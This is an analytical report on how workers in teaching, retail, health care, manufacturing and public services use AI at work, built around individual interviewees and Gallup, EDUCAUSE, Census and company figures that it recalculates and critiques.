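Joyce Hatzidakis, a 60-year-old high school art teacher in Riverside, California, told O'Brien and Sanders that she began experimenting with chatbots to "clean up" her messages to parents. She scribbles a note without worrying about the wording and tells the AI what tone to use. Then she rereads the result and has the AI edit it again if it isn't right. She also has AI help with letters of recommendation since, as she put it, "there's only so many ways to say a kid is really creative."

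In both cases Hatzidakis already knows what she wants to say, so she can check the result quickly. Checking is harder for the investment banker Andrea Tanzi, because he uses AI to condense documents he may not have read. In recommendation letters, the chatbot could add unearned praise or make letters from many teachers sound alike.

Hatzidakis says she gets fewer complaints from parents. That is one teacher's impression, but surveys of hours saved would miss this benefit. O'Brien and Sanders don't report how often she uses AI.

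Writing to parents is a common use of AI in schools. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) lists it among the more common uses in one US district, where 94% of educators used AI in some capacity and 56% used it regularly. In the United Kingdom, 41% of teachers used AI for letters to parents in autumn 2025 and 54% used it for lesson planning, according to Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*. Among district and school leaders, communications were the most common operational use of AI, according to Langreo's *Nearly 1 in 3 District and School Leaders Skip AI for Operations* (2026).

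### What an official tool changes

Hatzidakis started with ChatGPT and switched to Google's Gemini when her school district made it the official tool. Districts usually provide an official tool through staff accounts, so teachers don't have to pay for a subscription or get around the school's internet filter. Student access can matter too. RUHS Media (2025), a student news outlet in Redondo Beach, California, covered another district's decision to unblock Gemini. Staff there wanted an AI tool that met age and privacy guidelines and that all students could use, regardless of family income.

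Schools face a privacy question similar to the one banks face. A message to a parent may contain a student's name, grades and behavior. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, a federal law, generally bars schools from disclosing education records without a parent's consent, but it allows them to share records with a company that performs a service for the school under the school's control. A district can write those conditions into its contract and forbid the company to train its models on what teachers type. No such contract covers a teacher's personal chatbot account, so it is safest to leave out anything that identifies the student.

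District-approved tools can still produce inappropriate images. LAist reported that a Los Angeles student asked Adobe Express for Education, design software provided by her teacher, for a picture of a red-haired girl with braids and long stockings. It produced sexualized images of women in lingerie, and other parents said they got similar results on school-issued computers.

Training is easier to organize when everyone uses the same software. CalMatters (2026) reports that the Riverside County Office of Education offers teachers workshops and a certificate in using AI, and that Google has announced a three-year partnership to train up to 6 million educators. Google has a commercial interest in teachers learning its product.

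Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey for the Walton Family Foundation, found that 68% of teachers had taken no AI training from their school or district by spring 2025, and that more had taught themselves (52%) than had learned from their employer (31%). Offering more courses won't reach everyone. Education Week's *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (2026) reports that in a national survey of 651 teachers in early 2026, 13% were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching and another 24% were only slightly eager.

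### What teachers do with AI

For the Walton survey, Gallup questioned 2,232 public school teachers from 18 March to 11 April 2025, and 60% said they had used AI tools for their work or teaching during the school year. The share was 66% in high schools and 55% in elementary schools. It was 69% among teachers with up to five years' experience and 55% among those with more than twenty.

Gallup then asked how often teachers used AI for each of nine tasks. These are the shares of all teachers who did so at least monthly, for eight of the nine:

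| Task | At least monthly |
|---|---|
| Preparing to teach | 37% |
| Making worksheets or activities | 33% |
| Adapting materials to students' needs | 28% |
| Administrative work, including emails | 28% |
| Making tests and quizzes | 25% |
| Grading and feedback | 16% |
| One-on-one instruction | 14% |
| Analyzing student data | 12% |

Teachers mostly used AI before or after class, and less often to judge students' work. Hatzidakis's messages to parents would count as administrative work. Ash reports in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* that 74% of teachers who used AI for administrative work said it improved the quality of that work, the highest share for any task.

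### The six weeks a year

Ash's title refers to the survey's best-known result. The 32% of teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. Gallup calculated this total from answers about individual tasks. For each task on which a teacher used AI at least monthly, it asked whether AI saved time, added time or made no difference, and how many hours a week it saved or added, to the nearest half hour. Gallup then trimmed the most extreme answers and added up the net savings on six tasks that don't overlap.

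Saving 5.9 hours a week over a 37.4-week school year comes to about 221 hours. Gallup divided that by a contracted week of 37.5 hours to get 5.9 weeks. But teachers actually work 50 hours a week, according to the same report, which makes the saving about 4.4 weeks. The estimate also covers only weekly users, whose savings average about 1.9 hours a week when spread over all teachers.

Even so, this is well above the Real-Time Population Survey's estimate of about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week for workers in general. Teachers may benefit more than most workers because they produce a lot of written material. The method could also inflate the total. A teacher who saves 20 minutes on each of six tasks saves two hours, but rounding each answer to half an hour makes it three. Rounding smaller savings down to zero should offset some of this, though people who have just said that AI saves them time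 may be reluctant to enter zero.

Saving time on a task also doesn't necessarily shorten the working week. In *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, Kenney (2026) reported that half of UK teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had increased their workload. American teachers may also spend the time they save on other parts of the job. In *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, Brenan (2026) found that 64% of those who used AI in the 2025-26 school year said it freed time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them.

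Brenan reported that 59% of K-12 educators used AI that year, almost the same as the 60% of teachers who did a year earlier. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, also reported from a separate survey that educators' use had held steady over the past year.

### School policies

Only 19% of teachers in Gallup's 2025 survey said their school had an AI policy. In those schools 70% of teachers had used AI, compared with 60% in schools without one. Time savings averaged 2.3 hours a week per teacher with a policy and 1.7 without. Gallup calls the first figure 26% greater, but it is about 35% greater. (The 1.7 hours are 26% less than the 2.3.)

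Weekly users saved almost as much time in schools without a policy (5.6 hours) as in schools with one (6.0). Most of the difference therefore comes from how many teachers used AI every week. A policy may encourage hesitant teachers to start, but schools where many teachers already use AI also have more reason to write one.

Formal rules were still rare a year later. In February and March 2026, Gallup asked 2,069 teachers about guidance on using AI for ten tasks. Ash and Senseman reported in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18% had received formal guidance on at least one task, 48% had only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared norms, and 34% had none. 58% had no guidance on grading, where a mistake can directly harm a student.

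Existing guidance seldom discouraged AI use, but most of it didn't encourage use on tasks such as grading either. Even when a school has a policy, teachers may not understand it. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) takes that figure from Stanford's AI Index, which also found that half of schools had no policy. With an official tool like the one in Hatzidakis's district, teachers know which software to use, but they may still not know whether the district objects to using AI to help write a recommendation letter.

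### College staff

Figures for colleges can be far higher than Gallup's. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, surveyed 1,960 staff and faculty from 29 September to 13 October 2025 for *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*. It found that 94% had used AI tools for work in the previous six months. Of those users, 38% did so daily and another 34% weekly, so about 36% of all respondents were daily users.

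The most common uses were brainstorming (63%), drafting emails (62%) and summarizing long documents or meetings (61%). Faculty and staff used AI for much the same things, except that 63% of faculty had used it to create learning activities or assessments, compared with 32% of staff. Only 11% of respondents said their employer required them to use AI.

Just 54% of respondents knew of any policy or guidelines on using AI for work. Some of the others may have missed an announcement, but 38% of executive leaders, who would often be the ones to approve a policy, didn't know of one either. EDUCAUSE reasonably concludes that many institutions have none. More than half of respondents (56%) had used AI tools that their institution didn't provide, although only 10% said it offered none of the tools they wanted.

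### Why the percentages differ

EDUCAUSE's 94% and Gallup's 63% come from surveys only a few weeks apart. They differ partly because EDUCAUSE defined AI broadly, including software with some AI features, such as Adobe Acrobat, while Gallup let respondents decide what counted. The difference in who answered probably matters more. EDUCAUSE ran its survey with associations for institutional researchers, business officers and human resources staff, whose members mostly work at desks. People who care about AI were also more likely to answer a survey about it. Gallup's panel members did not sign up to discuss AI, and the college employees among them can include cooks and groundskeepers.

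Surveys of teachers also disagree with one another:

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup Workforce, fall 2025 | K-12 employees of all kinds | AI in their role, a few times a year or more | 56% |
| Gallup and Walton, spring 2025 | Public school teachers | Any AI tool for work that school year | 60% |
| RAND, spring 2025 | English, math and science teachers | AI for planning or teaching | 53% |
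| Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024-25 | Teachers | AI use during the school year | 85% |

Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) gives the figure from RAND, a research organization, and says it had risen by more than 25 points in a year. The Walton survey drew its teachers from RAND's panel at about the same time, so recruitment can't explain the seven-point gap between the two figures. RAND asked only about planning and teaching, while Gallup also asked about grading and other work. RAND's figure also left out subjects such as art, which Hatzidakis teaches.

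GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports a Center for Democracy & Technology figure of 85%, which is 25 points above the Walton figure for the same school year. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so the two surveys must have reached different kinds of teachers or counted different things as use.

The Walton question should produce a higher figure than the Workforce question. It included examples such as chatbots and lesson preparation, which help people remember using AI, and people could answer yes if they had used it once during the year. The Walton survey also excluded custodians and bus drivers, who have less use for a chatbot at work. However, the Workforce figure is from about seven months later, and any growth in AI use during that time would have narrowed the gap.

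## Retail, and the Home Depot clerk

Retail had the lowest AI use of the ten industries in Gallup's fall 2025 survey. 33% of its employees were total users, the same share as in August, while 19% were frequent users and 10% were daily users. Retail's users used AI about as regularly as users in the workforce as a whole, unlike in schools, where many employees used AI but few used it regularly.

The table sorts employees by how often they used AI in fall 2025, so that each person counts only once.

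| Use of AI at work | All employees | Retail | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12% | 10% | 2 |
| A few times a week, but not daily | 14% | 9% | 5 |
| A few times a month or a few times a year | 20% | 14% | 6 |
| Total users | 46% | 33% | 13 |

AI use at work in retail was 13 points below the national figure. Less-than-daily use accounted for 11 of those points, give or take a point or two for rounding. The remaining gap, in daily use, is about the size of the margin of error, which would be 2.2 points with 1,500 retail respondents, so daily use in retail may have been no lower than average.

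Some of retail's daily AI users work in offices. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Home Depot takes its next step into AI* (2026) puts the company's headquarters staff at about 18,000, just under 4% of its more than 470,000 employees (Home Depot, 2026). According to Kell's *How Home Depot is rebuilding retailing with AI* (2026), its office workers have Microsoft Copilot, and its programmers use Anthropic's Claude to write software. If other retailers had the same mix of staff, and every headquarters employee used AI daily, headquarters staff would account for less than 4 of retail's 10 points. Online retailers have relatively more office staff, but many of the industry's daily users probably work in stores and warehouses.

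### An AI assistant in the electrical department

Gene Walinski, 70, works in the electrical department of a Home Depot in New Smyrna Beach, Florida. He took the job in 2025 after decades in the car business. He told O'Brien and Sanders that he uses an AI assistant on his personal phone about once an hour during his shift, when customers ask about supplies he is not "100% familiar with". Without it, he said, there would be "a lot of shrugged shoulders". Home Depot didn't ask him to use AI or try to stop him.

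Walinski is among the one in ten retail workers who use AI daily. He shows what is possible on a shop floor, but he is far from typical, since two-thirds of retail workers don't use AI even a few times a year. He may be unusual among daily users too, but "daily" is the highest category on Gallup's scale, so it doesn't distinguish between people who use AI once a day and those who use it more often.

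The Home Depot clerk also has more reason to ask a chatbot than most store workers do. He was new to the trade, and a Home Depot store stocks about 40,000 different products, according to the company's *Investor Meeting* (2025). A supermarket cashier gets far fewer questions that a chatbot could help with.

### What changes when the phone is his own

Confidentiality matters less for a store clerk than for a banker or a teacher, because a question about a dimmer switch rarely contains anything private. Using a personal phone has other drawbacks.

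A general assistant has no direct link to the store's stock system, so it might recommend a suitable dimmer but be unable to tell Walinski whether his store has one or which aisle it is in. That gap has narrowed somewhat, since shoppers could browse Home Depot's goods in ChatGPT by June 2026, according to Kell.

Home Depot also has no record of what Walinski asks, so it can't learn from his questions which products confuse its staff. If a customer came back to complain, the store would have no copy of the assistant's answer. Its rival Lowe's checks whether employees use the company's own assistant regularly and ask the right questions, according to a Lowe's executive interviewed by OpenAI. A survey of firms about their AI use could also miss Walinski's.

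The most serious risk is wrong advice about electrical goods. In American homes, a circuit with 12-gauge copper wire normally has a 20-amp breaker, which cuts the power before the wire gets too hot. A 30-amp breaker would fit many of these panels but let the wire carry more current than is safe. An experienced electrician would notice if an AI assistant recommended the larger breaker, but a clerk who asked because he didn't know might not. Walinski can read the packaging or ask a colleague, and O'Brien and Sanders report no case of the assistant misleading him. A company's own tool can make the same mistake, but the company can test it in advance and correct an error for every store at once.

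### AI use outside the employer's plans

Like Walinski, other employees use AI without direction from an employer. In August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at work, but only 37% said their organization had implemented it. At least 8% of employees therefore used AI without reporting that their organization had implemented it. Kemp reasons that some of them used personal AI tools and others did not know about their employer's strategy.

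The same subtraction gives a minimum of 8% in the fall and 4% in August 2026, when Gallup found that 53% of employees used AI and 49% said their organization had adopted it. The true shares must be higher, because many people whose employers have adopted AI don't use it. If 70% of the employees who reported adoption in August 2025 had used AI, people who used it without knowing of any adoption by their organization would have made up 19% of all employees. The falling minimum doesn't prove that this kind of use became rarer.

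These figures don't distinguish a clerk who uses a chatbot on his own phone from one who uses company software and has never heard of the company's AI plans. The second case is probably common in stores. In August 2025, 23% of employees didn't know whether their organization had implemented AI, and Kemp found more uncertainty among part-time, on-site and frontline workers, groups that include much of the retail workforce.

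### Home Depot's own tools

Home Depot had begun to offer its store staff AI tools by the time Walinski spoke to the AP. The National CIO Review reported that in May 2025 Ann-Marie Campbell, who runs the company's US stores, said it was introducing generative AI to give employees quick access to product and operational knowledge on their "HD phone", the company's handset. HR Dive described the tools as a way to access Home Depot's knowledge base. By December, Campbell told investors, the phones had also replaced hours of training videos in the back room with product guides and demonstrations that staff could open on the shop floor.

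O'Brien and Sanders don't explain why Walinski used his own phone instead. He may have found a general assistant easier to question, or he may not have known what the company's handset could do.

The closest official equivalent to his assistant is Magic Apron, which Home Depot launched for online customers in March 2025. It draws on the company's project expertise, its product catalog and information from the internet, according to Retail TouchPoints. The company planned from the start to build tools for store staff on top of it. In January 2026, when the AP published its story, Home Depot was still testing, in selected stores, a customer version with live stock and product locations. The employee tools it announced at the same time were for headquarters.

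By June 2026 Magic Apron could answer employees' questions, and Home Depot was in the early stages of putting it on their smartphones. In August Home Depot (2026) announced that the version with local store knowledge was live for customers and employees in all of its more than 2,000 US stores. It can give a product's aisle and bay and check whether other stores have it. People can type, dictate or upload a photo, so a clerk could photograph an old switch that a customer has brought in.

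Even with access to the catalog, Magic Apron was not useful to everyone. Jordan Broggi, the executive responsible for it, told Kell that at its launch "the consumers loved it and the pros hated it". It asked professional contractors questions that were too simple, and Home Depot took the contractors' version offline to improve it. Contractors also shop in the electrical department, so a clerk there needs better answers than a tool for beginners can give.

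Magic Apron receives millions of questions a month, but Home Depot's announcement doesn't separate employees' questions from customers'. The company has published more about how it uses computer vision, which analyzes images of the shelves, and an app called Sidekick to help staff see what needs restocking. Campbell credited these and an earlier inventory tool with better product availability, including a 1.4-percentage-point rise since 2023 in the share of products on the shelf and ready to buy. An employee who restocks shelves with Sidekick's help may still answer "never" when Gallup asks about AI.

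### Lowe's and Walmart

Lowe's was quicker to give every store a conversational assistant. In May 2025, it launched Mylow Companion in all its more than 1,700 stores, on the handheld devices employees already carried, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Lowe's Deploys AI-Powered Assistant for Associates Chainwide* (2025). Chain Store Age's *Lowe's rolls out AI assistant for store associates* lists product details, project advice and inventory among its features.

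The app shares a foundation with Mylow, the company's assistant for customers. NVIDIA, which supplies some of the software, says Mylow uses OpenAI models fine-tuned, or further trained, on Lowe's own data. Mylow also uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up current information, such as whether a product is in stock and where it is, and gives it to the model along with the question. This means the assistant doesn't have to rely on what the model learned in training, though the model can still misread a question or give bad advice about a project. Separate controls, called guardrails, restrict what the assistant can answer.

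By May 2026, Lowe's had added voice features and Spanish to Mylow Companion, and employees had asked it more than 5 million questions (Lowe's, 2026). About 300,000 employees can use the app, according to an OpenAI (2026) customer story, so that is an average of about 17 questions each in a little over a year. Walinski would ask that many in about two shifts at one question an hour.

Seemantini Godbole, the company's chief information and AI officer, described one question per employee per day as the measure of success. Over the first year, employees averaged about one question each every 23 days. Days off lower that average, and use may have grown since the launch, but most employees must have used the app rarely or not at all.

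Walmart (2025) reported much heavier use of an assistant that had been available to its staff for five years. In June 2025 the assistant had more than 900,000 weekly users and received over 3 million queries a day. The announcement concerned tools for 1.5 million employees, so about 60% of them used the assistant in a given week. Employees averaged about two queries a day, roughly 45 times the rate at Lowe's.

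The two assistants are used for different tasks, which probably explains much of that difference. Walmart's staff use theirs to find out which aisle the hand soap is in or when they work tomorrow, and every employee needs to know their schedule. At the time of the announcement, Walmart planned to add generative AI that would turn long process guides into short instructions, such as how to accept a return without a receipt.

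The share of Walmart employees who used the assistant every week was also nearly twice the share of all retail workers who told Gallup they used AI even a few times a year. Walmart may be ahead of other retailers in adopting AI, but many of its employees probably don't think of looking up a shift as using AI. If Gallup had named such assistants in its question, retail's total might have been well above 33%.

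### Results, and the clerk's job

The main published result from these tools is a small rise in customer satisfaction. In November 2025, CX Dive reported that satisfaction scores at Lowe's were 2% higher among customers whose store employee used Mylow Companion, and Retail Dive reported the same figure in May 2026. OpenAI gives the increase as 200 basis points, or two percentage points, which equals a 2% increase only if the score started at 100.

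This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the app. An employee who takes out a device to look for an answer is already making an effort, and customers may be rewarding that. Lowe's has also introduced new training programs, which its executives credit with improving service.

Lowe's executives also describe large time savings on particular tasks. One told OpenAI that when the plumbing expert was away, three people could spend 30 minutes helping a customer replace an outdoor tap, and that one employee can now do it in minutes. Another AI tool turns a contractor's handwritten list or photograph into a price quote, which the company says now takes minutes instead of days. These are the companies' own examples, and OpenAI sells the models behind Mylow Companion. Neither company reports how often such savings occur.

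Walinski told O'Brien and Sanders that he isn't afraid of losing his job to AI, because a store like his depends on contact between people. A Home Depot spokesperson made a similar point when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked whether the company's AI tools would affect jobs, saying the tools would give staff more time to solve customers' problems in person. That doesn't settle whether the company will need as many people.

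Since August 2026, a customer in Walinski's aisle has been able to scan a code and ask Magic Apron the same question. His confidence therefore depends on customers still preferring to ask a person, even one who looks up the answer on a phone. AI may also change which clerks a store wants to hire. According to OpenAI, newer employees at Lowe's use Mylow Companion frequently, while experienced ones use it for questions outside their usual departments. An assistant that fills gaps in experience helps a newcomer from the car business, but it could also make an employer less willing to pay for someone with twenty years of selling electrical supplies. Home Depot still presents experience as an advantage, and Campbell told investors in December 2025 that the tenure of its hourly staff was the highest since 2017.

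## Health care, manufacturing and public services, and the pastor who declines

In fall 2025, total AI use was about 41% to 43% in health care, manufacturing, government, and community or social services, a few points below the national figure of 46%.

Gallup's articles give frequent and daily AI use only for health care, so it is harder to establish how regularly people in these industries used AI. The closest substitute for government data is data on the public sector, which also includes public schools.

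| Group, Q4 2025 | Total users | Frequent users | Occasional users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 41% | 25% | 16% | 13% |
| Public sector | 43% | 21% | 22% | — |
| All employees | 46% | 26% | 20% | 12% |

Health care was five percentage points behind the national figure in total AI use, but about level with it in frequent and daily use. About 61% of health care workers who used AI did so frequently, compared with 49% in the public sector. Teachers probably account for part of that difference, since many of them use AI only now and then. The public-sector figures may therefore understate how regularly people in government offices use it.

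### Clinical notes and other uses in health care

Paperwork probably explains why so many AI users in health care use it regularly. Doctors and nurses have to document every patient, while teachers write report cards only a few times a year. An AI scribe, for example, records and transcribes the conversation in the examination room and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs.

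*Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals* reports a survey of 524 health professionals in the United States and the United Kingdom. Documentation was the most common use. In the previous 30 days, 36.5% had used AI to help with documentation, 30.2% to search or summarize medical literature, and 24.4% to support clinical decisions. About three-quarters had used AI for at least one purpose. The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the sample may lean toward people who are comfortable with computers.

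Doctors use AI far more than the health care industry as a whole. More than 80% of physicians used it professionally in 2026, twice the share in 2023, according to an American Medical Association survey covered in HCN's *News & Notes*. The average physician had 2.3 uses for it, up from 1.1. The main uses were summaries of medical research (39%), care plans and discharge instructions (30%), and chart notes and billing codes (28%), according to *What Physicians Actually Use AI For Isn’t What You’d Guess*, an article by the IT company Netrio on the same survey of nearly 1,700 physicians. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

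Gallup's 41% is much lower because most health care workers are nurses, aides, receptionists, cleaners and other staff, not physicians. In another survey, *Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, 24.9% of physicians used AI every day, compared with 8.1% of other staff. Physicians made up about 14% of the respondents who gave their job but a third of the daily users. Overall, 10.6% of respondents used AI daily, close to Gallup's 13%.

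Health care compares less favorably with other industries in Census Bureau data from March 2026. About one in three health care workers had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of workers in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Adjusting for age, education, household income and employment characteristics widened the gap to 12.2 points. Health care workers were especially unlikely to use AI to generate ideas (19.6%, against 36% in other occupations) or for administrative tasks (17.4%, against 29.9%). They used AI more than other workers for only one of 11 activities, "medical care," which the questionnaire didn't define.

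The Census comparison is by occupation, while Gallup's is by industry. A hospital's accountants and programmers presumably count toward Gallup's health care figure but not the Census one, and they may raise Gallup's figure. The Census survey's response rate of only 10.4% is also a reason for some caution about an eight-point difference between occupations.

### Offices and production lines in manufacturing

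Total AI use in manufacturing rose three points between August and the fall, which is well within the likely margin of error. The difference between roles inside companies is probably more interesting. In Q2 2025, Gallup found that 27% of white-collar employees used AI frequently, compared with 9% of production and front-line workers, whose share was down slightly from 11% in 2023.

Those figures cover all industries, but they suggest how a manufacturer could have average AI use even if hardly anyone on its factory floor uses it. If half of its staff worked in production and half in offices, and both groups used AI at these rates, 18% of its employees would be frequent users, close to the national figure of 19% at the time.

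### AI that workers may not report

Production workers may also work alongside AI without reporting it in a survey. Suppose a camera photographs each part on a conveyor belt, a model trained on pictures of good and faulty parts identifies the defects, and a mechanical arm pushes them off the belt. The worker who packs the remaining parts has never typed anything into an AI system. Elsewhere, sensors record a motor's vibration and software compares the readings with those from before earlier breakdowns, but the maintenance technician sees only a work order to replace a bearing.

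Gallup asks how often people use AI in their role. The packer and the technician could both answer "never", either because they don't know the equipment contains AI or because they don't think of themselves as using it. For the packer, "never" is arguably the right answer, since it is the company that uses the AI.

The way people think of AI makes such answers more likely. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots. Another 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. None of the published categories is specifically about factory equipment.

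Anton Dahbura, an AI expert at Johns Hopkins University, said Gallup's figures probably understate AI use because workers may not notice the AI that is increasingly part of business applications, according to WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*. Hospital staff could likewise fail to report using software that marks an X-ray as urgent.

One way to look for unnoticed AI use is to ask about particular tasks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a survey that defined AI broadly, gave examples such as machine learning and voice recognition, and asked about 11 tasks. In March 2026, 55% of workers said they had used AI for at least one of them. A month earlier, 50% of employees in Gallup's survey were total users.

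This suggests that naming the tasks uncovered little hidden use. The Census figure includes people who had used AI only once, while Gallup's total leaves out anyone who used it once a year or less. That group was about 5% of employees in Gallup's fall survey, enough to account for the whole difference. But the Census Bureau mentions tasks like writing, searching for information, coding and managing logistics. It doesn't mention working next to a machine that runs on AI, so the comparison provides little evidence about factories.

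### Government and social services

In the public sector, total AI use rose from 17% in Q2 2023 to 28% in Q2 2024 and 43% in Q4 2025. Makridis's typical examples are a federal analyst who drafts a report with a chatbot and a state administrator who automates emails with an AI assistant. He suggests that use could grow quickly because these tools are cheap and require little training, so employees can try them without much help from IT.

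Makridis also points to a change in federal policy. Before the White House issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, many federal AI projects put privacy, security and purchasing rules ahead of rapid adoption. The memorandum can explain only part of the increase, because most public employees work for state and local governments, which it doesn't govern, and use had already risen 11 points by Q2 2024.

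Scott Segal, a 53-year-old social worker in northern Virginia, regularly uses AI to find information that helps connect elderly and vulnerable patients with health care resources. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) interviewed him for *‘I don’t need help’*, an AP article on Gallup's February 2026 survey. His job could fall under either social services or health care, and such overlaps are another reason not to read much into a one- or two-point difference between these industries.

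### Who says AI makes them more productive

AI use in health care is modest, but the workers who use it are relatively positive about the results. In the February survey, Kemp found that AI users in health care and in technical and professional roles stood out for reporting productivity gains. Users in service and office support roles more often said AI had little effect, no effect or a negative one. O'Brien and Sanders report that about 6 in 10 users in health care, technology and management said AI had made them at least somewhat more productive, compared with 45% in service jobs.

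The result for office support workers is surprising because they spend much of the day on documents and messages, which chatbots handle well. Working at a desk is evidently not enough to make AI useful. Kemp doesn't say what held them back. Perhaps many of their tasks are already short, or their employers' software handles the repetitive parts.

Even when few workers in an industry use AI, most of those who do can find it helpful. If health care's total use was still 41% and 60% of those users benefited, about 25% of all health care workers would have benefited.

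The other 59% may not benefit equally if they start using AI, because people who find it useless tend to stop using it. In workplaces where AI was available, about a quarter of non-users said they had used it at work and had not found it helpful.

Differences between jobs may also matter. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that AI users are more likely to already hold quality jobs. A doctor can often choose which tasks to use AI for, while a call center worker may have to use whatever the employer installs.

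### The pastor's two reasons

The Rev. Michael Bingham is pastor of the Faith Community Methodist Church in Jacksonville, Florida. He is the only one of the four workers in the AP's January story who rejects AI for a central part of his job. O'Brien and Sanders don't place him in any of Gallup's industries.

Bingham asked a chatbot about Anselm of Canterbury, a medieval theologian known for arguing that God's existence follows from the idea of God, and got what he called "gibberish". He said he would never ask a "soulless" machine to help write his sermons and relies on "the power of God" to guide him through ideas. He also said that "you want a human being, to hold your hand if you're dying."

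Bingham's first reason, that chatbots are unreliable, depends on the chatbot. O'Brien and Sanders don't say which one he asked or when, and a better model might explain Anselm correctly. Bingham was also well placed to notice the mistake, while a member of his congregation who asked the same question might have believed the answer.

Unreliability also doesn't usually make people give up AI altogether. Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, has found fabrications in AI legal research, even from tools built for lawyers. She still uses ChatGPT to help write diplomatic letters and emails, because "sometimes you get heated" in her profession. She can see at once whether a draft expresses what she means, while checking legal research takes much longer.

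Bingham's second reason, the worth of human presence, would hold even if chatbots were more accurate, because what matters at a deathbed is that another person is there. Preparing a sermon is mostly desk work, and AI could certainly produce a draft, but his objection there is about where the ideas should come from. Neither point rules out using AI for the church newsletter, for example, and O'Brien and Sanders don't report whether he would.

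Segal also values the human connection in his work, but he uses AI regularly and thinks it could soon replace him. His backup plan is a business that accompanies patients from one appointment to the next, especially those who have been sedated and have no family to pick them up. He expects that work to be safe for another 10 or 15 years. Both men think physical presence is hard to replace, but only Bingham treats it as a reason to keep AI out of the rest of his work.

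### Why other non-users decline

In February 2026, Gallup asked employees why they used AI infrequently or not at all. The table covers people whose organizations make AI tools available. It combines figures from Kemp with two approximate ones from O'Brien and Sanders's April article.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
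| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |
| Have used AI at work and didn't find it helpful | about 25% | — |
| Don't feel prepared to use AI effectively | about 20% | — |

The non-users' percentages add up to more than 200%, so the average non-user gave at least two reasons, as Bingham did. His experience with Anselm is closest to the fifth reason, one of the less common ones. Most non-users apparently object to AI for reasons other than a bad experience with it at work.

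His second reason has no exact match in the table. An employee who thinks a machine has no place in pastoral care might choose ethical opposition, but so might one who worries about AI's energy use or copyright. Someone who spends the day at bedsides might instead say that AI can't help with the work. Non-users and infrequent users differ most on these two answers, by 18 and 17 points. They differ by only 5 points on privacy, which seems to worry people about equally whether or not they have started using AI.

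The most common answer, a preference for the current way of working, can reflect more than habit. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks, which makes her a frequent or occasional user by Gallup's definitions, depending on how she reports weekly use. She still makes her own PowerPoint slides because it took her time to develop the skill and she is proud of doing that work herself.

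Kemp wrote in the fall release that lack of utility was the most common barrier to using AI. In the February figures it ranks behind habit, privacy and ethics. The two findings may reflect different questions or different groups of employees, because the February percentages leave out everyone whose employer doesn't make AI available. That probably excludes many production workers, home health aides and caseworkers, some of whom might use AI if they had it.

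## Why the industries differ

In fall 2025, total AI use was 44 percentage points higher in technology than in retail. Industries differ in how much of their work happens at a desk, what tasks people do there, how many leaders and managers they employ, and whether employers provide AI and encourage its use. Each of these differences could explain part of the gap.

These explanations can only account for averages, and none of them reliably predicts what one person will do. The investment banker Andrea Tanzi uses AI daily, as one would expect from his job. But the Home Depot clerk Gene Walinski also uses it daily, on a shop floor, while the pastor Michael Bingham won't use it even to prepare sermons, which is mostly desk work.

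### Remote-capable jobs

Gallup calls a job remote-capable if the employee says it could reasonably be done remotely, even if they work on site. These are typically desk and office jobs, according to Kemp. In the fall 2025 wave, people in such jobs were at least twice as likely to use AI as other employees.

| Job type, Q4 2025 | Total users | Frequent users | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-capable | 66% | 40% | 19% |
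| Not remote-capable | 32% | 17% | 7% |

The gap in total use was 34 points, up from 13 in Q2 2023, when the shares were 28% and 15%.

If job type were the only thing that mattered, an industry's total use would depend entirely on s, its share of remote-capable jobs:

total use = 66s + 32(1 − s) = 32 + 34s

For the whole workforce, the 46% rate of total use implies that 41% of jobs are remote-capable. The same calculation gives 39% from frequent use and 42% from daily use, so the national figures are consistent.

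Two outside sources help to judge the shares that individual industries would need. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified occupations by their working conditions, ruling out those that require, for example, daily work outdoors. They estimated that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely at home, and they call this an upper bound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *52.5 percent of workers in financial activities teleworked in June 2026* (2026) counts people who actually worked at home for some or all of their hours. That share should be lower than the share with remote-capable jobs, because many people with such jobs go to the office.

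| Industry | Total users, Q4 2025 | Remote-capable share needed | Jobs people could do at home (Dingel and Neiman) | People who teleworked, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 132% | 72% | 47% |
| Finance | 64% | 94% | 76% | 59% |
| Colleges and universities | 63% | 91% | 83% | 18% |
| Professional services | 62% | 88% | 80% | 56% |
| K-12 education | 56% | 71% | 83% | 18% |
| Health care | 41% | 26% | — | 18% |
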